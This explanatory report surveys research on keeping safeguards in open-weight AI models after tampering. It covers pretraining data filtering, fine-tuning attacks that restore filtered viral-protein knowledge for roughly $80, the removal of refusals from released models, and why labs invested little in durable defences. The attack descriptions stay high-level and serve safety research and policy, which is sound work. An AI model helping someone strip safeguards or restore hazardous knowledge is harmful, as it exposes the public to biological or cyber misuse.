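| 650 million | About $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Recovery took no more than 1.4 billion tokens at any size, less than half a per cent of the tokens used in pretraining. Restoring the largest model's predictions about mutations cost even less, roughly $16 to $23. Larger models learned faster from each step of fine-tuning, but they needed more tokens in total because filtering had left them further behind. This offers some hope that filtering will be harder to undo in still larger models. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite trend in language models, where larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their pretraining.

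Maiwald and colleagues found that even permitted data restored some of the lost ability. Fine-tuning the largest filtered model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins closed 63% of its gap with the original unfiltered model in predicting viral mutations. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered model remained behind. In *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, fine-tuning on harmless data had not changed the hazard scores.

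Seven of the study's 12 authors worked at UK AISI. The others had no affiliation or came from Oxford, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio or the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts. None listed a frontier lab. The team trained the models on Isambard-AI, a supercomputer that the British government funds and the University of Bristol runs. They withheld the models, the filtered data and the fine-tuning code to limit misuse of the findings.

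### Why protein models may be a poor guide to language models

The most important difference is the attacker's access to data. Public databases contain most viral protein sequences, so the study left out the cost of finding them. The $80 is therefore close to the full cost for a protein model, but for a language model, suitable texts may be harder to get than computing time.

The attacks also differed in length. The *Deep Ignorance* team stopped after 305 million tokens, when its filtered models were still behind. The protein team continued for up to four times as many, so part of the apparent difference in durability may come from when each team stopped. But the counts aren't directly comparable, because a protein token is a single amino acid and a text token is part of a word.

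In another respect, language models may be easier to exploit, because a user can supply the missing information in a prompt. This usually isn't possible with a model like ESM-2. For the same reason, Maiwald and colleagues expect filtering to be weaker in protein models that can look up related sequences.

The researchers trained each model only once and for fewer steps than the original ESM-2, and longer training would probably have increased the effect of filtering. ESM-2 is also relatively poor at predicting viral proteins, and the tests measured such predictions, not the ability to cause harm. These limits give developers no reason to expect that filtering alone will protect a small biological model. The researchers suggest that developers may also need to restrict access to such models, or governments and databases may need to restrict access to the most dangerous data.

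### The first author of *Deep Ignorance* has second thoughts

Kyle O'Brien reached a similar conclusion about language models, writing in an online discussion in autumn 2026 that *Deep Ignorance* may have made filtering look too strong. The paper reported the attacks that worked but presented filtering mainly as a success. O'Brien now thought it should have stressed that filtering is not enough for a model anyone can download.

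O'Brien had also revised a 2025 argument that a filtered model with a search tool was unlikely to help an attacker much, since the attacker could read the search results without it. By 2026, AI agents could do much more with what they found. O'Brien could already write code but still gained a great deal from agents that ran experiments around the clock. Similarly, an attacker who has the right papers might still benefit from a model that can plan and carry out work based on them.

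A robust safeguard would therefore have to stop a model from later learning a hazardous subject, and from reasoning about it when a user supplies the facts. O'Brien thought this required new science, not just larger versions of known methods, and that open-weight developers had barely begun to invest even in filtering. O'Brien still expected open models to be valuable for safety research and was not arguing against them.

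Some readers disagreed with the warning. One asked which companies were treating filtering as a robust solution, because they had seen few open-weight developers discuss it. The 2025 survey supports that impression, but UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that unnamed developers have sometimes used filtering to justify releasing weights.

Another reader argued that the concern was misplaced because companies that advertise filtering usually release weak models. O'Brien gave K3.1 Pro as a counterexample: the model was powerful, and its filtering had made headlines although the measured effect of the filtering was small. The reader doubted that the model was as good as its benchmark scores suggested, and expected that the weights Moonshot eventually published would be unimportant. TechNode later described the published weights as those of Moonshot's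 flagship model, which weakens that objection. A third participant had become more optimistic about filtering.

O'Brien's concern is compatible with the original results. The disagreement is mostly about whether companies will treat filtering as one layer of protection or as enough to justify publishing a model.

### A framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

In November 2026, Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, helped write guidance on this question, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. Three people at Z.ai wrote it with five at Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety and governance. Stephen Casper, who led the attacks in *Deep Ignorance*, was among those who gave feedback. The document accompanies a more general framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The laboratory had helped show in 2023 how little fine-tuning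 it takes to remove refusals.

The guidance applies only to open-weight models whose risky abilities approach or match those of the best models. It asks their developers to do the following:

1. **Before training**, filter hazardous material from the data and estimate how much more dangerous the model would be without its safeguards.
2. **Before release**, attack the model by fine-tuning it, editing its weights and changing its internal activations, and give auditors full access. Developers should also compare it with what people can already obtain, and repeat the relevant tests after any major change.
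3. **At release**, consider intermediate options, such as access for approved researchers, and publish detailed documentation.
4. **After release**, watch for altered versions on public platforms and share warnings with other developers.

A model falls into a green, yellow or red zone, depending on the results. A developer may publish a green model if its risk would remain broadly acceptable even after malicious fine-tuning. A yellow model requires further safeguards and a restricted or gradual release. A red model poses a risk that the developer should treat as unacceptable, such as a severe biological or cyber risk, and the developer should suspend its release.

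Concordia AI and Z.ai want developers to set these limits lower for open models than for closed ones, because filters and account checks cannot reduce the risk from open models. They rate data filtering among the most durable defences now available, but call it "not a complete defense". They describe tamper-resistant training as promising but unreliable.

The framework is voluntary, and developers would classify their own models. It sets no score at which a model moves from one zone to another. Two companies could run the same tests and reach different decisions, particularly because the assessment includes how well society could cope with misuse.

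Z.ai took the gradual approach with its recent release of GLM-5.3. The company first gave the model to approved security partners, then offered it through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is a clear change from 2025, when the survey found no mention of any of the five safeguards in Z.ai's documentation for GLM-4.5. But the order of release does not show whether Z.ai filtered GLM-5.3's training data or how the model behaved after tampering.

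## Why the work was divided this way

Frontier labs took part in some kinds of research on durable safeguards much more than others. The table lists 20 of the main works. "In-house" means a company did the work itself.

| Work | Year | Lead institutions | Known support | Frontier lab's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues: self-destructing models | 2022 | Stanford | Open Philanthropy and Knight-Hennessy fellowships; CIFAR | None |
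| Qi and colleagues: fine-tuning attacks | 2023 | Princeton, Virginia Tech, IBM Research, Stanford | US research agencies; Open Philanthropy fellowship; others | OpenAI gave credits |
| Yang and colleagues: *Shadow Alignment* | 2023 | UC Santa Barbara, Fudan, Shanghai AI Laboratory | Unknown | None |
| Lermen and colleagues: attack on Llama 2 | 2023 | Palisade Research | Computing from the Center for AI Safety | None |
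| Rosati and colleagues: representation noising | 2024 | Dalhousie and others | Canadian and German public money; Killam foundation | None |
| Tamirisa and colleagues: TAR | 2024 | Lapis Labs, Center for AI Safety, universities | Computing from the Center for AI Safety and public centres | None |
| Deeb and Roger: test of unlearning | 2024 | Harvard, MATS, Anthropic | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Qi, Wei and colleagues: durability study | 2024 | Princeton and others | Unknown | Google DeepMind |
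| O'Brien and colleagues: *Deep Ignorance* | 2025 | EleutherAI, UK AISI, Oxford | Chips from CoreWeave; payer of the main contract unknown | None |
| Chen and colleagues: data filtering | 2025 | Anthropic | In-house | Anthropic |
| Wallace and colleagues: attack on gpt-oss | 2025 | OpenAI | In-house | OpenAI |
| Shilov and colleagues: gradient routing | 2025 | Anthropic and its fellows | Unknown | Anthropic |
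| Rathi and Radford: token filtering | 2026 | Anthropic, Stanford | Unknown | Anthropic |
| Casper and colleagues: open problems and survey | 2026 | MIT and others | Unknown | None |
| Hossain and colleagues: *TamperBench* | 2026 | FAR.AI and others | Computing from the Center for AI Safety; Coefficient Giving; public money | None |
| Kuo and colleagues: attacks on defences | 2026 | Carnegie Mellon | Unknown | None |
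| GRAM: knowledge in separate modules | 2026 | Anthropic | In-house | Anthropic |
| Thinking Machines: test of Inkling without refusals | 2026 | Thinking Machines | In-house | None |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro: filtering of hacking data | 2026 | Moonshot AI | In-house | None |
| Maiwald and colleagues: protein models | 2026 | UK AISI and others | A British government supercomputer | None |

Lab staff or fellows worked on seven of the 20 papers, and OpenAI supplied credits for another. A different selection of papers would change these numbers, but the labs clearly favoured work on pretraining methods (four of the seven) and tests of safeguards or models (the other three). None of the seven was about tamper-resistant training. Anthropic, which does not publish Claude's weights, took part in five, while Meta, which published the Llama models, took part in none.

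### What counts of company research show

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about better use of human feedback in training, 19 about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 10 about robustness and 9 about safety evaluations. Only two were about unlearning. The study had no separate category for tamper-resistant training or data filtering, and it defined robustness as how a model handles unusual or hostile inputs, not how it behaves after someone alters its weights.

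The search missed some papers. Arthur Conmy, an interpretability researcher, commented under Stein-Perlman's post *IAPS* (2024) that the data left out about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability output. Even if the search also missed half of the unlearning papers, the true total would be only four.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) is a newer count that covers more companies. Among papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, it found 383 on safety and reliability from five companies (the four frontier labs and Microsoft) and 795 from six American universities. That was about 18% of the companies' papers and 13% of the universities', so the companies did not neglect safety research in general. Their work increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. But "alignment" here includes all training after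 pretraining, so the count probably doesn't separate ordinary refusal training from work on making refusals survive tampering.

The companies therefore did a lot of safety research, but little of it was about keeping safeguards in place after someone changes a model's weights. At least seven reasons could explain this.

### Labs that host their models have other protections

A company that hosts its model can block requests and close accounts. It needs durable safeguards mainly in case someone steals the weights or a customer gets harmful examples past the checks on its fine-tuning service. If this limited need were the main reason for the division, labs would study durability mostly when they were about to publish weights.

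OpenAI's record fits this explanation well, since it ran its large tampering evaluation just before releasing gpt-oss. Google DeepMind's choice of mitigations fits too. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists account bans, refusal training and resistance to jailbreaks as examples of work by Google DeepMind's mitigations team. Account bans work only on a hosted model, and anyone with the weights can remove refusal training.

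General safety frameworks also tend to depend on the developer hosting the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adapts an earlier framework that relied on customer checks, limits on what passes through the API, and oversight of where people use the model. A developer loses all three when it publishes the weights.

Google releases the weights of its Gemma models, and Meta did the same with Llama, so neither company could rely on hosting to protect these models. Yet neither appears to have published research on data filtering. Google's documentation for Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 reports no tampering evaluation. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that Meta had released its most advanced open-weight models without a public assessment under its own safety framework.

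Anthropic is an exception of the opposite kind, because it had less obvious need for durable safeguards than Google or Meta but took part in more of this research than any other lab. Hosting its models seems to have influenced which questions Anthropic studied more than whether it did this research. It studied how to keep knowledge out of a model or confine it to a removable part, which is useful for controlling access to a hosted model. It left open whether fine-tuning could restore hazardous weapons knowledge to its filtered models.

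### The public benefits and the developer pays

Casper and colleagues write that private companies currently have limited incentives to develop robust safeguards for frontier open-weight models. Most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise be victims of misuse, while the developer pays for the research and may end up with a weaker model.

Suppose two companies have equally good open models. One spends two months adding a safeguard that lowers its model's scores by five points, while the other releases its model immediately. Customers and attackers are both likely to choose the second model, so the first company would lose business and the public would be hardly any safer.

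In July 2025, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety testing. Within weeks of the model's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open-weight models of similar ability without comparable evaluations, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, an opinion article by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel. Open-weight developers may also have less money for such work. Hedlin notes that some report trouble raising capital because investors are less keen on companies that give their weights away.

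If developers avoided safeguards mainly because they make models worse, they would first adopt the ones that do the least damage. The documentation roughly fits this. Most developers in the 2025 survey mentioned choosing data with safety in mind, but none mentioned tamper-resistant training, which usually makes a model worse. When Moonshot later filtered hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, it kept the general coding tasks, which its customers probably care about more.

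Delaney and colleagues were more optimistic about unlearning. They considered whether each kind of safety research would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. Unlearning could prevent embarrassing leaks of personal information. It could also help a company convince regulators that a model lacked dangerous expertise, or remove a person's data under European privacy law without retraining the whole model. It would make a model more useful only by letting the company offer it in more settings. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do somewhat more unlearning research, and pointed to a Google DeepMind competition that had attracted more than a thousand teams.

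Most of these incentives do not require durability, however. A company that hosts its model and wants to stop it from revealing someone's address can benefit from unlearning even if a determined attacker with the weights could reverse it. So companies may have good commercial reasons to study unlearning but much weaker ones to make it resist tampering.

### Some experiments cost far more than others

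Computing costs explain much of what researchers outside the companies chose to do. Universities and nonprofits worked mainly on finished models, which they could download, alter and test cheaply. Outsiders who pretrained models for studies such as *Deep Ignorance* and the protein study had unusual help with computing.

Filtering also came late because people expected less from it. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues suggested in a footnote that removing dangerous text before training was likely to be less effective than unlearning. They wrote that a model might infer the missing information from the remaining text, and that removing too much could make the model worse at other things. A funder who shared this view would have had little reason to pay for a large pretraining experiment. The concerns were reasonable, but the experiments of 2025 gave evidence against them.

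Cost is a poor explanation for what the labs left undone. Anthropic could have run fine-tuning attacks on its filtered models for a tiny fraction of what it spent on pretraining them, and Google could easily have paid for such attacks on Gemma.

Some newer research may make pretraining experiments more affordable. *The Open-Weight Problem*, an article in the newsletter The Counterfactual, describes a study in which adding documents about well-behaved AI systems to a model's pretraining data cut its rate of misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of training produced most of this benefit, so other groups could try this on partly trained models without paying for a complete pretraining run. But the study was about behaviour, and filtering only the last tenth of the data would not remove hazardous knowledge that the model had already learned.

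### What funders preferred

In 2025, Open Philanthropy wrote in the part of its guide about jailbreaks that it cared more about inputs that accidentally make a model pursue bad goals than about users who ask it to do harm. It described this as a greater interest in safety than in security. Tampering is a security problem because someone removes the safeguards on purpose. The Alignment Project had a similar emphasis.

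A preference for misalignment research limited one large source of money for durable safeguards, but other funders supported the work. The AI Safety Fund asked for tamper-resistant models, and the Center for AI Safety provided computing power for TAR, *TamperBench* and the attack on Llama 2. UK AISI hired people to work on the misuse of open-weight models.

Published research in general also covered attacks and defences. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted AI safety papers by subject and found that the combined share on robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% in 2020 to 60% in 2025. The 2020 figure may be unreliable, because that year's percentages would fit a sample of only 34 papers. Still, the shift is large, and *Whose Safety?* connects it with the spread of chat models. Much of this research dealt with attacks through prompts, which matter to companies that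 host their models. Grant-makers and researchers may have been willing to fund and study work on misuse, but mostly of models with unmodified weights.

### Whether failure put researchers off

Testers broke one defence after another, and enough fine-tuning defeats every safeguard. Casper and colleagues suggest that researchers may therefore see work on durable safeguards as risky, with limited reward. If failure had driven researchers away, few new defences would have appeared after the discouraging tests of late 2024.

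Many researchers were still working on tamper-resistant unlearning in 2025. In their discussion of it, Casper and colleagues cite 26 papers on possible methods, 18 of them dated 2025, though one of those 18 is the final version of the TAR paper, which first appeared in 2024. These figures do not prove that the field was growing, because any survey written in late 2025 would include a lot of recent work.

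Academic researchers can benefit from this work even when their methods fail. One team can publish a defence that lasts a few hundred steps, another can publish the attack that breaks it, and both have contributed something. Failure can also attract funding. Open Philanthropy cited the weakness of existing unlearning methods as a reason to look for better ones.

If a company accepts a less capable model in return for a defence that somebody breaks the following month, it loses performance and gains almost no protection. The repeated failure of these defences therefore explains companies' reluctance to use tamper-resistant training better than it explains any shortage of academic interest.

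### Chinese developers and Western funders

By September 2026, most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese. Hedlin names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall, 2026) links their popularity to the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. American and British funders have little influence over the companies that make these models.

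But this cannot explain how the division began. In 2023 the most capable open-weight model was Meta's Llama 2, and universities and nonprofits were already doing most of the work on its weaknesses. Funders also mostly pay researchers rather than developers. If a university in California or Toronto publishes a good method, a company in Beijing can use it.

Nationality may be more informative about adoption. All five American developers in the 2025 survey mentioned safety-related choices of data, but only one of the four Chinese developers, Alibaba, did. Four of the five American companies still reported no tampering evaluation, so being within reach of Western funders and institutes was not enough. Chinese law put little pressure on developers. According to Özcan and colleagues, the country's 2023 rules on generative AI applied to both open and closed models but concentrated on content, intellectual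 property and users' rights.

Chinese organisations have also played a larger part in this work than the explanation suggests. In 2023, the Shanghai AI Laboratory helped produce one of the first fine-tuning attacks. At the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, Concordia AI and the American nonprofit FAR.AI held a workshop on governing open-weight models. The workshop contributed to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai.

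Developers in the two countries also use each other's models. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by open models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, in the final phase of training Inkling. An American developer that filters its own pretraining data may therefore need to check whether data from another company's model reintroduces some of the material it filtered out.

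### Work that the labs do not publish

Labs may know more about durable safeguards than they have published. Delaney and colleagues suggest that labs may not publish because a safety method might help competitors or foreign governments, a description of a defence might help attackers, and writing a paper takes time. They thought robustness research was especially likely to stay private. Strauss and colleagues add that companies have financial reasons not to publicise findings that could harm sales or attract regulation.

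This is at least partly true of filtering, which labs used in their products before they published research on it.

For durability, outsiders can check part of the claim. If a company had a secret way to make refusals last, it could use it in an openly released model, and people would have trouble removing the refusals. But Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release. OpenAI either had no such method, chose not to use it, or used one that failed. Outsiders can't check models this way while their weights are still private.

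The labs' statements also suggest that they relied on outsiders. Anthropic and OpenAI both pointed to outside research on durability. Thinking Machines, a smaller company, wrote that most of the work needed for safe open releases "happens outside our lab".

### Which explanations the evidence can separate

If hosting were the only reason for the division, Google and Meta should have done much more public research on durability, because both released the weights of some of their models. The cost to the developer can explain why they didn't. The rise of Chinese developers came too late to have caused the original division. The failure of earlier defences is also unlikely to have driven researchers away, because they kept proposing new ones.

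The evidence does not show whether companies avoided tamper-resistant training because it failed under attack or because it lowered model performance. The defences that lasted longest usually made the model worse, so companies had both reasons to avoid them. If companies also refused to use a defence that withstood outside attacks but lowered performance, the lower performance would be the likelier reason.

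It is equally hard to separate funders' preferences from a shortage of good proposals without seeing the applications that the AI Safety Fund rejected.

Outsiders also can't tell whether a lab that publishes nothing about the durability of a closed model has done no work on it. A lab worried about theft might test privately whether an attacker could restore filtered knowledge, and have good reason to keep the results secret. Disclosing the work to an auditor or a government institute could settle the question without helping attackers.

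The division most likely had several of these causes. Computing costs and early doubts about filtering led outside researchers to work on finished models, while labs concentrated on the models they hosted and had little commercial reason to make open models resist tampering. Funders' priorities probably reinforced this pattern, but there is less evidence that they created it.

### Whether the division was a mistake

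The division was arguably sensible. Delaney and colleagues argue that governments and philanthropies should consider what work companies are likely to do anyway, or they may pay to duplicate it. They also suggest that outside funders should support different approaches from the companies, so that society does not depend on just one. Universities could try many defences that needed little computing power and discard the failures, while labs with more computing power worked on problems that required it.

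Independence is another advantage of outside work. Delaney and colleagues warn that a company may design safety evaluations that its own models can pass easily, and that a contractor who wants more of the company's business may do the same. They therefore favour outside work on evaluations even where companies already do a lot of it. The history of TAR supports this, since a separate team found problems that its inventors had missed.

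It is also unclear, according to Casper and colleagues, how much risk open-weight models add to that from closed ones. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* argues that an open model adds little risk if people can already get the same abilities cheaply elsewhere. It also points out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and skill, which limits how many people can misuse them. If the added risk is small, a lab would have little reason to move its best researchers from other safety problems to this one.

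But according to the same framework, the difficulty of altering a large model protects the public only until one skilled team shares an altered copy that others can run.

Critics of the division think it left too much undone. Özcan and colleagues call for more investment in safeguards and say companies that publish weights should be equally committed to making them safe. The Counterfactual describes open-weight safeguards as severely understudied given the size of the risk and asks for more funding for pretraining research. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues still called protecting open-weight models an unsolved problem.

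The criticism is most convincing for work that outsiders could not do themselves, such as a controlled experiment on OpenAI's filtering at the size of gpt-oss. The lack of such an experiment matters because, according to UK AISI, some developers have used filtering to justify publishing weights. Specialisation is a poor reason to leave this experiment to outsiders, though it is a good reason to let them invent and attack defences.

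This division of work also does little to excuse companies that publish weights without reporting a tampering evaluation. Outsiders can attack a model before its release only if the developer gives them access, and after release the developer can't withdraw the weights. A basic fine-tuning test costs very little compared with training a model, and the developer can run it before deciding whether to publish.
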